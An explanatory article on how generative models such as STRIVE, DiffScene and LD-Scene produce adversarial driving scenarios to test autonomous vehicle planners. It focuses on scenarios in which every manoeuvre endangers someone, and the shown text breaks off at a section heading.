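# Generating Rare Driving Scenarios with Moral Trade-offs to Test Autonomous Vehicle Planners

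## What a planner is tested on, and what makes a driving scenario ethically hard

An autonomous vehicle is a car that does all the driving itself, usually only in certain areas or conditions. Its developers test the driving software in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads. Simulation is best for dangerous situations because a simulated crash injures nobody and engineers can repeat the same few seconds many times. Scenario generation is the field that produces these situations, using experts' lists, recordings of real traffic and, increasingly, generative AI.

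That field gives little attention to situations in which every manoeuvre open to the car leaves somebody at substantial risk, and the car's choice decides who. For example, on a street with two lanes running the same way, a pedestrian might step out from between parked vans into the path of an automated car while a second car, with people in it, occupies the next lane. Braking may not be enough, and swerving around the pedestrian means steering into the second car. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving*, reviewed 31 primary studies and ten earlier surveys and identified the limited integration of ethical and human factors as one of three persistent gaps.

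### Planners and scenarios

The software in an automated car is often divided into modules. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which sensors such as cameras and radar collect data, a perception module identifies objects and road events, a planning module works out where the car should go, and a control module carries out the plan. A rival design, called end-to-end, uses a single system that runs from sensor input straight to control. The planner is the software that chooses the path and speed of the ego vehicle (the automated vehicle under test) over the next few seconds. Its output is a trajectory, which is a sequence of positions, headings and speeds over time.

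Planners differ in what determines their choices. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos et al., 2024), which presents the widely used planning benchmark nuPlan, classifies the existing designs. A classical planner searches for the trajectory with the lowest cost, using a cost function that engineers write and tune by hand. An imitation learner copies what human drivers did in recordings. A reinforcement learner improves by trial and error in a simulator, where a reward function scores each attempt. A planner learned as a mapping from observations to actions, often by reinforcement learning, is called a policy.

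Planners are tested on scenarios. *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2022) defines a scenario by its static surroundings (road shape, signs, traffic lights), the starting states of the moving road users, and how those road users then behave. In nuPlan, a scenario lasts 15 seconds. The planner receives a goal, a route and the last two seconds of observations, and must return a trajectory for the next eight seconds.

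### Replaying a recording and closing the loop

The simplest test, called an open-loop test, replays a recording. The planner proposes a trajectory at each moment, but the ego vehicle always follows the path that the human driver took. The score measures how far each proposal lies from what the driver did. In the street scene, the test would check whether the planner agrees with one driver on one occasion, and a planner that proposed braking where the driver swerved would lose points for that difference alone.

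In a closed-loop test, the ego vehicle's actions change what happens next. The nuPlan simulator passes the planned trajectory to a controller, which turns it into steering and acceleration. A simple model of the car moves accordingly, and the planner then faces the new situation. Errors can build up as this cycle repeats. *CriticalScenes* (2026) points out that a trajectory that looks reasonable when compared with a recording may turn out differently when the planner has to replan repeatedly.

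Open-loop and closed-loop tests can give very different results. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared several planners on nuPlan scenarios. GC-PGP, a learned planner, and PDM-Hybrid, the paper's own planner, scored almost the same in open loop, at 83 and 84 out of 100, but scored 55 and 92 in closed loop with reactive traffic. Later work by a Waymo team, summarised in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving* (2026), found that the two measures are correlated within a single family of architectures, but that the relationship does not hold across families.

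If other road users simply repeat their recorded movements, a car that followed the ego vehicle at a safe distance will drive into it when the planner brakes earlier than the human did. Motional's *2023 nuPlan Challenge* calls such crashes false collisions and avoids them with reactive cars. These cars keep to the middle of their lane and follow the Intelligent Driver Model, which sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead. Pedestrians and cyclists still repeat their recorded movements, because Karnchanachari and colleagues judged them too uncooperative to model well.

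Both simplifications matter in the street scene. The simulated pedestrian will not jump back and the driver in the next lane will not move over, so the simulator can make a situation look hopeless when two alert people would have got out of it. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) tests for the vehicle side of this weakness by feeding traffic simulators ego movements that depart from the recording and checking how the surrounding vehicles respond.

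### Where unusual movements come from

Traffic recordings contain few emergencies, so a tester who wants a pedestrian to step into the road usually has to invent the movement. Random changes to a recorded path can easily produce a pedestrian who accelerates faster than a person can. Testers can avoid most of these errors by sampling plausible trajectories from a trajectory model, which is a generative model trained on recorded traffic.

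Training adjusts the model's parameters, θ, to make the recorded movements as probable as possible. In the notation of Ding and colleagues, it maximises the sum of log p_θ(x) over the recorded scenarios x, where p_θ(x) is the probability that the model assigns to x. After training, the model turns random noise into new movements with much the same statistics as the recordings. It assigns a high probability to a pedestrian waiting at the kerb, a low one to a pedestrian stepping out without looking, and almost none to a pedestrian crossing at the speed of a car. A scenario generator can search for movements like the second, which are unlikely but well within what people do.

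The plausibility of a generated scenario is only as trustworthy as the recordings used to train the model. The nuPlan data, for instance, leave out night and heavy rain, so a model trained on them has no basis for estimating how people move in either. Rare movements also have the fewest recorded examples, which makes the model's probabilities least reliable for the events that safety testers want to examine. A sample can show that an event could happen, but it is poor evidence of how often it would.

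### Four classes of scenario

Small changes to the street scene produce quite different tests. In the routine version, which resembles nearly all recorded driving, the pedestrian waits, the car passes, and nobody is in danger.

In a dangerous but avoidable scenario, the pedestrian steps into the road, but the car can either brake hard and stop in time or go around them in an empty lane. Ding and colleagues' example of a child who runs into the road after a ball fits this category if some competent driver or planner could have avoided hitting the child. The right answer is to avoid the collision, so a planner that hits the pedestrian fails the test.

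If the pedestrian steps out immediately in front of the bumper, neither braking nor steering can change whom the car hits. This is an unavoidable scenario in which the planner has nobody to choose between, but braking still matters because it lowers the impact speed.

A trade-off scenario falls in the narrow range between those two. The pedestrian is too close for the ego vehicle to stop but far enough away for it to swerve, and there is an occupied car in the next lane. Every manoeuvre leaves substantial risk, but to different people. Braking mostly endangers the pedestrian, while swerving shifts the risk to the occupants of the other car and the ego vehicle's own passengers.

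The class a scenario falls into depends partly on the tester, who must judge what counts as "substantial" and choose when the scenario starts. The starting moment matters more. A scene that is a trade-off if it starts when the pedestrian appears may be avoidable if it starts five seconds earlier, when the planner could have slowed down because of the parked vans. A careful planner would arguably seldom end up in a trade-off, which is a good reason to test the earlier seconds as well. Trade-off scenarios are still needed because people also step out where nothing gave warning, and the planner has to respond.

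Methods that look only for danger do not separate these classes. Ding and colleagues write the generation of safety-critical scenarios as a maximisation:

θ̂ = arg max E[g(F(x))], with x drawn from p_θ.

Here F(x) is the driving system's response to scenario x, and g measures danger, for example by the collision rate. If g counts collisions, a crash the system could have avoided, a crash it could do nothing about and a trade-off all get the same reward, so the search returns them mixed together. To find trade-offs, g should instead compare several manoeuvres from the same start and rise only when all of them are bad and they harm different people.

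### How long one would wait on the road

Suppose that a given trade-off scenario occurs once in 100 million miles. This assumed rate was chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, but it is close to the rate of traffic deaths, which the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) gives as 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles.

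Write f for the chance of the event in any one mile, here 1/100,000,000, and assume that all miles are alike and independent. The chance of a mile without the event is 1 − f, and the chance of n such miles in a row is (1 − f)^n. For a very small f this is almost exactly e^(−fn). The chance of seeing the event at least once is therefore

P = 1 − e^(−fn).

P reaches 0.95 when e^(−fn) falls to 0.05. This requires fn = ln 20, or about 3.0, so n is about 300 million miles. After 100 million miles, the average distance per event, the chance of having seen at least one is only 63%.

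*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, uses the same algebra to calculate how far a fleet must drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The answer is 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

Fleets have since grown enough to cover the distance. The robotaxi operator Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, which at the assumed rate gives a 93% chance that its cars have met the event at least once. About 50 million of those miles came in a single quarter, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026). But these miles were driven after deployment, on streets with real pedestrians, and one encounter is little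 evidence of how a planner handles the event.

Even estimating how often something happens takes many more encounters. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a rate to within 20% requires about 96 events, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the fatality rate of human drivers. Varying the pedestrian's distance, or replacing the second car with a motorcycle, would require further encounters for each variation, and the developer would have replaced the software long before enough of them occurred. In simulation, the tester can specify and run each variation.

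### A ranking that nobody wrote

In a trade-off scenario, the planner has to output a trajectory, and every trajectory puts more risk on one person than on another. Over many scenarios, its outputs amount to a ranking of people, even if no one intended one.

PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner at the core of the entry that won the 2023 nuPlan competition, shows how this happens. According to Dauner and colleagues, it builds 15 candidate trajectories by pairing three lateral positions (the centre line of the lane and one metre to either side) with five target speeds. It simulates each for four seconds, scores them by rules close to nuPlan's own, and picks the best. If the best would still collide within two seconds, the planner applies an emergency brake instead.

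In the street scene, none of this planner's candidates makes a full change into the next lane. If they all hit the pedestrian, they all score zero and the emergency brake takes over. The pedestrian then bears the remaining risk, while the people in the second car bear very little. The list of candidates and the choice of fallback put people in cars first, even though no engineer wrote that priority into the planner.

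Learned planners acquire a ranking in other ways. An imitation learner copies what the recorded drivers did in emergencies or, because there are so few of those, extrapolates from calmer driving. In reinforcement learning, the ranking comes from the reward. If every collision carries the same penalty and every option involves a collision, a smaller term such as progress or comfort can determine whom the car hits, so equal penalties do not make a policy neutral.

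PDM-Closed primarily ranks positions on the road. It has no representation of what a person is worth, and it would brake in its lane for a cardboard box too. But a pedestrian who steps out is in front of the car, and the occupants of other vehicles are often beside it, so ranking positions can in practice also rank people.

Ordinary test scores do not show any of this. The closed-loop score in nuPlan is a weighted average of measures such as progress and comfort, multiplied by several factors, one of them for collisions. That factor is 1 if the ego vehicle causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits an object such as a traffic cone, and 0 if it hits a vehicle, a cyclist or a pedestrian. A planner that brakes and strikes the pedestrian therefore scores zero, as does one that swerves and strikes the second car while straddling two lanes. The severity of the impact does not affect this score, although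 *LLM-Assist* (2024) describes the official metrics as including a calculation of the kinetic energy transferred.

Newer benchmarks have kept the principle. *nuReasoning* (2026) uses the same three values. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) is stricter in that it counts every contact with a vulnerable road user (a pedestrian, cyclist or other person with no vehicle body around them) as the ego vehicle's fault, but its collision score is still yes-or-no.

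Contacts from behind generally don't lower a planner's score under these rules. Replayed traffic cannot brake, so it would be wrong to blame the planner for the recording's failure to react. On a real road, though, a crash can cause serious harm even when the planner is not at fault. The Arizona news report *Data* (2026) describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after an oncoming car hit them. Under nuPlan's rule for contacts from behind, the Waymo would lose no marks for the collision. That may be right as a matter of blame, but it means the score does not account for the death.

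Combining results from more scenarios does not show whom a planner puts at risk. *nuPlan-R* (2025) reports a success rate, the share of scenarios in which a planner scores above zero. Suppose one planner always brakes into the pedestrian and another always swerves into the second car. On a set of trade-off scenarios, both would have a success rate of zero. Telling them apart requires recording, for each person in the scene, the probability that a collision injures them multiplied by the severity of the injury.

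## STRIVE: searching a learned model of traffic for plausible crashes

STRIVE, short for Stress-Test Drive, is a scenario generator that starts from crash-free recorded traffic and changes how the other vehicles move until the planner under test has a collision. Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*. Earlier generators usually chose one or two attacking vehicles in advance and adjusted their movements directly. STRIVE instead searches inside a trajectory model trained on real traffic, which limits how unrealistic the resulting movements can be.

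*Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) credits STRIVE with introducing this kind of search, and the chipmaker NVIDIA has used it in its DRIVE Sim simulator, according to NVIDIA's *Generating AI-Based Potential Accident Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*. Newer generators, many of them diffusion models, have since overtaken STRIVE, which now serves mainly as a baseline. But many of them share its aim of finding crashes that the planner could have avoided. That aim makes STRIVE, as published, a poor fit for trade-off scenarios.

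### Compressing traffic into latent variables

STRIVE's trajectory model is a variational autoencoder, a set of neural networks that compress data into a few numbers, called latent variables or latents, and rebuild the data from them. Training determines what the latents stand for, without human labels.

The first network, the encoder, takes two seconds of each vehicle's past movement, the six seconds that followed, and the map. It outputs a probability distribution over 32 latents for each vehicle, and the model samples values from this distribution. The decoder takes these sampled latents, the past movement and the map, and must reconstruct the six seconds that followed, which it is not given. It can do this well only if the latents capture what the past movement does not determine, such as whether a car will turn or go straight.

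A third network, the prior, takes only the past and the map as input and predicts which latents are likely. After training, drawing latents from the prior and decoding them gives every vehicle a plausible future, so generating new traffic no longer requires the encoder.

All three networks learn together by minimising

L = ‖Y − Y_rec‖² + w_KL · KL(q ‖ p) + w_coll · L_coll.

The first term is the squared distance between the decoded trajectories Y and the recorded ones. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution q is from the prior's distribution p. Reducing it trains the prior to assign high probability to the latents that the encoder infers from real driving. The last term penalises vehicles that overlap or leave the drivable area.

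The decoder works in half-second steps. At each step it combines information about all the vehicles, so one car's braking can affect another's path. It then outputs each vehicle's acceleration and change in turning rate. A kinematic bicycle model, which treats a car as having one front and one rear wheel, converts these into positions. Even a very unlikely latent therefore decodes into a path that a car could roughly follow, although the driver's behaviour may make no sense.

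### Moving the latents until the planner crashes

The search begins with the encoder's latents for a recorded scene and leaves the first two seconds unchanged. In each of 200 rounds, STRIVE decodes the latents, lets the planner drive among the resulting vehicles, scores the outcome and shifts the latents slightly in the direction that improves the score. A scene with ten vehicles takes six to seven minutes.

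Finding that direction requires gradients, which many planners cannot provide. STRIVE therefore gives the ego vehicle its own latent and repeatedly adjusts it so that the decoded path matches the one the planner drove. The search computes gradients through this approximation of the planner. For the rule-based planner in the experiments, the approximation was off by 1.23 metres, less than a third of the car's length.

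The latents of the other vehicles change so as to minimise a sum of four terms:

L_adv + L_prior + L_init + L_coll.

L_adv rewards a collision with the planner. It adds up the squared distances between the ego vehicle and every other vehicle at every moment, each multiplied by a weight proportional to e^(−distance). A vehicle two metres away gets about 20 times the weight of one five metres away, because e³ is about 20. The search therefore concentrates on whichever vehicle is already closest to a crash, so nobody has to pick the attacker beforehand. When Rempe and colleagues removed these weights and two other safeguards, all the vehicles converged on the ego vehicle at once.

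L_prior keeps the movements plausible. It is the average over vehicles of −γ log p(z), where p(z) is the probability that the prior assigns to a vehicle's latents z. L_init keeps the latents close to their starting values, which came from real driving. L_coll stops the other vehicles from hitting one another or leaving the road.

The factor γ is one minus the vehicle's total δ, so it is close to zero for the likely attacker. In the experiments, the penalty for unlikely behaviour had a weight of up to 1 for distant vehicles and as little as 0.005 for the attacker, so the plausibility check is weakest for the driver whose behaviour most needs checking. Rempe and colleagues relaxed the penalty because their traffic recordings contain no collisions, and they found it difficult to make any vehicle hit the planner under a strong prior.

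### The second search and the scenarios it discards

The ego vehicle cannot avoid some of the resulting crashes. To identify these, a second search changes the ego vehicle's latent while keeping the other vehicles as close as possible to their new trajectories. It must also readjust their latents, because the decoder can change their paths when the ego vehicle's path changes. The search looks for a likely ego trajectory that stays on the road and avoids collisions for eight seconds, two seconds longer than the generated future, so that the trajectory does not end just before another crash. If the search fails, STRIVE discards the scenario.

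Rempe and colleagues give the example of an ego vehicle squeezed by several cars, which they consider uninformative for evaluating or improving a planner. That is reasonable if the purpose is to teach the planner to avoid collisions. But in a trade-off scenario, by definition, no manoeuvre keeps everyone safe, so a filter of this kind, if it works, removes every trade-off in which all the options end in a collision.

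Not all of the discarded scenarios are trade-offs. For the rule-based planner, the first search ran on 496 scenes and caused a crash in 27.4% of them, or about 136. The second search found no escape in 13.2% of those, or about 18. Some of these probably had an escape that the search missed. When Rempe and colleagues tried many settings of the same planner on scenarios without a known solution, an average of 11.8% of the settings avoided the crash, compared with 29.8% for scenarios with a known solution.

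The filter also errs in the other direction, because it has access to the whole future and can avoid a collision by reacting before there is anything to react to. In one published example, the solution is not to enter the roundabout where the crash would happen. The filter could likewise classify a real trade-off as avoidable if its solution has the ego vehicle brake for a pedestrian who has not yet moved.

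A tester could look for trade-offs among the discarded scenarios by repeating the second search with one collision penalty left out at a time. If no trajectory avoids every collision, but one avoids the car ahead by hitting the car alongside and another does the reverse, the planner has a choice of whom to endanger. The planner has no such choice if every trajectory hits the same vehicle. Leaving out penalties would require only a small change to the search, because the penalty for hitting other vehicles is already a sum over those vehicles, but the tester would still have to add a measure of injury.

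STRIVE also suppresses rear-end crashes, a common source of trade-offs. In several early scenarios, a car ahead braked suddenly, the planner braked too, and a third car hit the ego vehicle from behind. Rempe and colleagues added a penalty against such crashes and barred any vehicle outside the ego vehicle's forward 180 degrees from acting as the attacker, reasoning that a rear-end crash usually reflects the following driver's negligence. But emergency braking moves some risk from the people in front to the people behind, and a test without rear-end crashes cannot measure that.

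### Results on two planners

The scenes came from nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 twenty-second drives in Boston and Singapore. Rempe and colleagues extracted 1,200 eight-second sequences and kept only those in which another vehicle could plausibly reach the ego vehicle, which left fewer than 500. The main experiments used only cars and trucks. In a small additional demonstration, they chose a pedestrian or cyclist as the attacker in advance and produced collisions with both, but reported no success rates.

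One of the two planners, Replay, repeats the recorded human path and cannot react. STRIVE made it crash in 43.7% of scenes, and the second search found an escape in 82.4% of those crashes. The other planner is rule-based. It predicts that vehicles will follow their lanes and picks the path that covers the most distance at a low estimated probability of collision. It replans five times a second but cannot change lanes. STRIVE raised its collision rate from 1.2% on the unmodified scenes to 27.4%, and the second search found an escape in 86.8% of the crashes. The rule-based result is more useful because a planner that never reacts is easy to hit.

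Rempe and colleagues sorted the generated crashes into ten groups by the other vehicle's direction and heading relative to the ego vehicle. Head-on crashes were the most common. This is due more to the planners than to the roads, because one planner could not react and the other could not leave its lane. Crashes from behind were the most likely to have no solution.

The team then used the generated crashes to retune the rule-based planner, trying 432 combinations of settings such as maximum speed and acceptable collision probability. Tuning on ordinary and generated scenes together reduced crashes in the generated scenes but increased them in ordinary driving. The team removed most of that conflict by giving the planner a second group of settings and a neural network to decide when to use it. The results on scenes held back for testing were as follows.

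| Planner version | Collisions, ordinary scenes | Collisions, generated scenes | Mean collision speed, generated scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned on ordinary scenes | 4.6% | 68.6% | 10.48 m/s |
| Tuned on both | 6.0% | 51.4% | 13.88 m/s |
| With a second group of settings | 4.6% | 54.3% | 10.86 m/s |

The second version had a quarter fewer crashes in the generated scenes than the first, but the mean relative speed at impact rose by about a third. Impact energy grows with the square of speed, so at these mean speeds each crash would involve about 75% more energy, and total impact energy would rise despite the fewer crashes. Avoiding slow crashes alone is unlikely to explain the whole rise in mean speed, because the avoided crashes would have had to average only about 0.3 m/s. A planner tuned to have fewer collisions may therefore do more harm, and a test that counts collisions would record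 the change as an improvement.

These percentages also leave out every scene in which all 432 combinations crashed. Many of the head-on scenes fell into this group because the planner could not change lanes, so "unavoidable" can describe a limitation of the planner as well as the situation on the road.

### Would anyone drive like that?

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation*, object to adversarial methods because real drivers rarely try to hit anyone. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) describes the trajectories produced by simply minimising distance as overly aggressive. If the objection holds, a failed test may show only that the planner cannot cope with behaviour it would not meet from real drivers.

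STRIVE uses its learned prior to keep crashes plausible, and the original experiments give some support for this approach. Rempe and colleagues compared STRIVE with a method that adjusts one attacker's acceleration directly and has no traffic model. In the 139 scenes where both methods caused a crash, STRIVE's attackers accelerated about half as hard (0.98 against 2.00 m/s²) and left the drivable area less often (10.8% against 16.5%). Their motion was also far more probable under the learned prior, but that is weak evidence because STRIVE used the same prior to generate it.

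STRIVE's crashes compare less favourably with real ones. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares generated crashes with trajectories reconstructed from real crashes in a large study of everyday driving. The real drivers increasingly braked in the last four seconds before impact. The attackers generated by STRIVE and by *LD-Scene* (2025), a diffusion-based successor, mostly kept accelerating and showed little emergency response. Distraction would not explain this acceleration, although it could explain a failure to brake.

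Part of the problem is the relaxed penalty for the attacker. When Rempe and colleagues applied the same penalty to the attacker as to the rest of the traffic, and dropped the term for staying near the recording, the attacker's behaviour became much more probable and 30.5% of scenes still ended in a crash. The share of crashes with a solution fell from 86.8% to 76.1%. The two sets contain different scenes, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that more typical traffic can produce crashes that are harder to avoid, which would help someone looking for trade-offs.

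Dyro, Foutter and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Extreme Behavior Generation for Improved AV Testing*, made plausibility a fixed limit that the search may not cross. They left the latents alone and changed the weights θ of a trained model that predicts how a vehicle will move. Near the trained weights θ*, the loss rises by approximately

½ Δθᵀ H Δθ, with Δθ = θ − θ*,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. The directions in which H is largest are those in which a small change makes the model fit its training data much worse. The method estimates these directions and forbids any movement along them. It also keeps the total change within a radius r. Within those limits, it brings the attacker as close as possible to its target. Strengthening the reward for a crash cannot buy less plausible behaviour, as it can when plausibility is one term in a sum.

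With a model called MTR, this produced 505 collisions, which the team sorted into eight groups. In one example, a driver takes a right turn too wide and hits traffic waiting in the oncoming lane, a mistake that people make. The simple braking policy under test responded to every attacker in the four fastest groups but failed to brake in 59% and 55% of cases in the two slowest, where most impacts came from the side.

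How well the limit works depends on the choice of r, though. Dyro and colleagues adjusted r until each of ten sample scenes contained a mild collision, judging the behaviour by eye, and did not check the results against real crashes. A model whose weights still fit the training data well on average may also predict something very odd in one scene.

The learned prior therefore only partly answers the objection. It can exclude movements unlike anything in ordinary traffic, but recordings without crashes show little about how people behave just before one. Peng, Guo and colleagues supply that information by retrieving a similar real crash and using its timing to guide the generator. Simulating this behavior accurately matters especially for trade-offs. If the driver in the next lane would brake when the ego vehicle swerves, a simulation in which that driver speeds up exaggerates the harm of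 swerving and can change which option looks worse.

### Realism against the number of crashes

Generators that produce more crashes tend to produce less realistic traffic. In *CounterScene*, Jing, Hao and colleagues (2026) measured this on 100 nuScenes scenes, using average distance from the recorded movements as one measure of realism. Over horizons of eight to ten seconds, a cautious diffusion model called CTG had a collision rate of 2.0% and an average deviation of 2.48 metres, while STRIVE had 15.3% and 2.72 metres. Repeatedly sampling from an autoencoder without any search gave a collision rate of 13.3%, so STRIVE's search added little in this test.

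The team's own method, CounterScene, reached 22.7% with a deviation of only 1.88 metres. It finds the road user whose caution is keeping the scene safe, such as a driver who is giving way, and removes that caution while the others react normally. The trade-off between causing crashes and staying realistic therefore comes partly from altering the wrong vehicle. Distance from the recording is also an imperfect measure of realism, because any crash must depart from a recording in which nobody crashed.

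Other successors keep the autoencoder and replace the search. *Safety-Critical Traffic Simulation with Guided Latent Diffusion Model* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses diffusion. It raised the collision rate against a rule-based planner from STRIVE's 22.7% to 38.2% and cut the time from 610 to 172 seconds. The attacker left the road less often, but it hit a bystander's car in 5.7% of scenes, compared with 0.9% for STRIVE.

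Gong and colleagues used about 500 recorded emergencies and many simulated ones to train a network that turns the latents of ordinary scenes into those of dangerous scenes. Near misses occurred in 45.8% of their scenes, compared with 30.2% of STRIVE's, but the average share of vehicles in a collision was lower, at 1.6% compared with 7.0%. None of the scenes they learned from contains a collision, so their method is even less suited than STRIVE to finding situations in which somebody will be hit.

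*SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests for an escape while generating the scenario, rather than afterwards. Every half second, the attacker may choose only from the 20 movements that a traffic model considers most probable, out of 3,969. A second network estimates whether the best possible driving could still avoid a crash, and the generator heavily penalises any movement after which it could not. STRIVE at least produces some inescapable scenarios before discarding them, whereas SaFeR tries to avoid generating any.

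SaFeR's definition of an escape, however, considers only the distance between the ego vehicle and the attacker, so a swerve that avoids the attacker but hits a pedestrian would count as a success. SaFeR could therefore generate a trade-off scenario and classify it as avoidable.

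## DiffScene and later diffusion models: steering generated traffic towards danger

STRIVE adjusts one set of latents until the planner crashes, and must repeat this search for every scene. Many newer generators use a diffusion model, which builds a trajectory from random noise in a series of small steps. At each step a tester can push the trajectory towards an objective, and starting from different noise gives different trajectories. The technique would work with many objectives, but the published generators mostly use it to make something hit the ego vehicle.

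### From noise to a trajectory

Xu, Petiushko and colleagues, in *DiffScene*, a 2025 conference paper, write a trajectory τ as a table with one column for each moment, holding the vehicle's state and the action it takes. Training adds a little random noise to every entry, K times over:

τ_k = √(1 − β_k) · τ_{k−1} + √β_k · ε.

Here ε is Gaussian noise and β_k sets how much of it step k adds. The factor in front of τ_{k−1} shrinks the previous trajectory slightly so that the values don't grow without limit. After the last step, almost none of the original motion remains.

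A neural network then receives a noisy trajectory and the step number, and estimates the clean trajectory. Training minimises the average squared distance between its estimate and the true trajectory. To do this well, the network must learn what normal motion looks like, for instance that a car moves roughly in the direction it is facing.

Generation runs the process backwards. It starts from pure noise and draws each cleaner version from a normal distribution:

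τ_{k−1} ~ N(μ_θ(τ_k, k), Σ_k).

The network supplies the mean μ, and the covariance Σ_k sets how much randomness is left at that step. After K draws, the noise has become a new trajectory.

### Shifting every step

Guidance changes only the mean. If J(τ) is a score that rises as a trajectory comes closer to what the tester wants, and g is its gradient, the step becomes

τ_{k−1} ~ N(μ + Σ_k g, Σ_k).

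The shift comes from sampling trajectories in proportion to p(τ)·e^{J(τ)}, so that each has to be both plausible and high-scoring. Close to μ, J is nearly linear, with gradient g. Multiplying a normal distribution by e^{g·(τ−μ)} gives another normal distribution with the same covariance and a mean shifted by exactly Σ_k g.

The covariance in this formula makes guidance stronger at early steps. Suppose J rises by 2 for every metre a car moves towards the ego vehicle. Guidance then moves the car 50 cm at an early step where the variance of its position is 0.25 m², but only 2 cm near the end if the variance has fallen to 0.01 m². The objective therefore mostly determines the broad course of events, such as whether a driver cuts in, and the network generates the detail.

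At every step the network also moves the trajectory back towards its training data, so guidance doesn't need a separate plausibility penalty like STRIVE's. A large enough weight on J can still outweigh this effect.

### DiffScene's three objectives

Xu and colleagues add up three scores, each with its own weight:

J = λ_s J_safe + λ_f J_fun + λ_c J_con.

The safety score J_safe is −D plus a bonus for a collision, where D is the smallest distance between the guided vehicle and the ego vehicle. The functionality score J_fun is the share of its route that the ego vehicle fails to complete, so it also rewards blocking the road. The constraint score J_con subtracts the gap between the guided vehicle's speed and a normal driving speed at every moment. The framework also allows penalties for harsh acceleration or breaking traffic rules, but the experiments use only the speed penalty.

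Two of these scores are hard to differentiate because the collision bonus jumps at the moment of contact and route completion depends on how the planner reacts. Xu and colleagues therefore trained a second network to predict J from a trajectory. For each type of scenario, they generated 5,000 trajectories, ran them in the simulator to get the true scores, and used 4,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. They then used the gradient of the predicted J to guide generation.

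DiffScene also takes several gradient steps after each denoising step, instead of the single shift described above. Taking more gradient steps produced more collisions but also paths further from normal driving, so the number of steps sets the trade-off between danger and realism. After each round, the method resets the guided vehicle's starting state to its true value, because a crash is of little use if the vehicle had to start somewhere else.

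### Results in simulation

Xu and colleagues ran the tests in the simulator CARLA, using three situations from a US government list of common events before crashes: negotiating a crossing, another vehicle running a red light, and a right turn. Each generator produced 100 scenarios, from ten routes with ten random seeds each. The researchers generated these against one reinforcement-learning policy and ran them on three others, so the generator never had access to the policies under test.

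None of the three policies crashed in ordinary scenarios. In DiffScene's scenarios, they crashed in 85%, 87% and 79% of runs across the three situations. STRIVE, which the team adapted to the same simulator, reached 72%, 73% and 53%. The other five baselines, which included a rule-based search, direct optimisation of the attacker's path and an adversary trained by reinforcement learning, had crash rates from 19% to 71%.

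DiffScene's paths were also the closest to normal driving on all three measures of path shape. However, the reference for normal driving was a reinforcement-learning policy in CARLA, and the training data were 6,995 CARLA trajectories from other such policies. The comparison therefore shows that DiffScene's attackers drive like simulated drivers, which is weak evidence that people would drive that way. Even by this standard, the attacker was within 1 m/s of normal speed less than half the time, partly because it had to accelerate from a standstill.

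Xu and colleagues then retrained a policy for 500 episodes on crossing scenarios. The test set mixed scenarios from all the generators.

| Scenarios used for retraining | Collision rate afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| STRIVE | 76% |
| Best baseline (Learning-to-collide) | 32% |
| DiffScene | 26% |

These averages leave out runs in which the policy completed less than 30% of its route, so a policy cannot score well by refusing to drive. The result is encouraging for training, but if retraining removes most of the collisions, most of them were avoidable, and few can have been trade-offs in which every option ends in a crash. The main experiments also include only one other vehicle, so the planner might trade its own passengers' safety against the other driver's, but it cannot choose between two people outside the car.

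### A language model writes the objective

Changing DiffScene's objective means writing new code and retraining the network that predicts it. *LD-Scene* (2025) uses a language model, GPT-4o, to write the code. A user describes the attack in plain language, such as an overtaking car that hits the ego vehicle at high speed. GPT-4o classifies the request as weak, medium or strong, sets the weights within a fixed range for that level, and fills in the missing part of a template for the guidance function. If a test run fails, GPT-4o repairs the code in response to a second prompt.

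The diffusion takes place in STRIVE's latent space, with STRIVE's encoder and decoder unchanged. *AdvDiffuser* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier system, supports the use of latents. It compared diffusion on raw trajectories with diffusion in latent space for scenes with many vehicles. The best samples ended an average of 931 metres from the recorded vehicles' final positions with raw trajectories, and 2.21 metres with latents.

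On nuScenes recordings with a rule-based planner, the vehicle chosen as the attacker hit the ego vehicle in 40.75% of LD-Scene's scenarios. Without guidance the rate was 1.26%, so the guidance accounts for nearly all these crashes. LD-Scene's attacker left the road less often than STRIVE's (12.5% against 18.9%), but it hit a bystander's vehicle in 4.9% of scenarios, more than five times STRIVE's rate, despite a penalty for doing so.

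The requested level had a less predictable effect. The collision rate rose from 30.6% at the weak level to 40.8% at medium, but was 39.3% at strong, possibly because a fast overtaking car can easily mistime its move. The requests mention low and high impact speeds, which matter a great deal for injury, but the published results give the attacker's acceleration and not the speed at impact.

*CrashDiffuser* (2026) instead controls the direction of the collision. A model that handles both images and text chooses whether the attacker should strike from the front, side or rear, and a diffusion model generates the movement. This control could be useful for trade-off scenarios, because the side of a car protects its occupants less well than the front.

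### One step, and only the most dangerous vehicles

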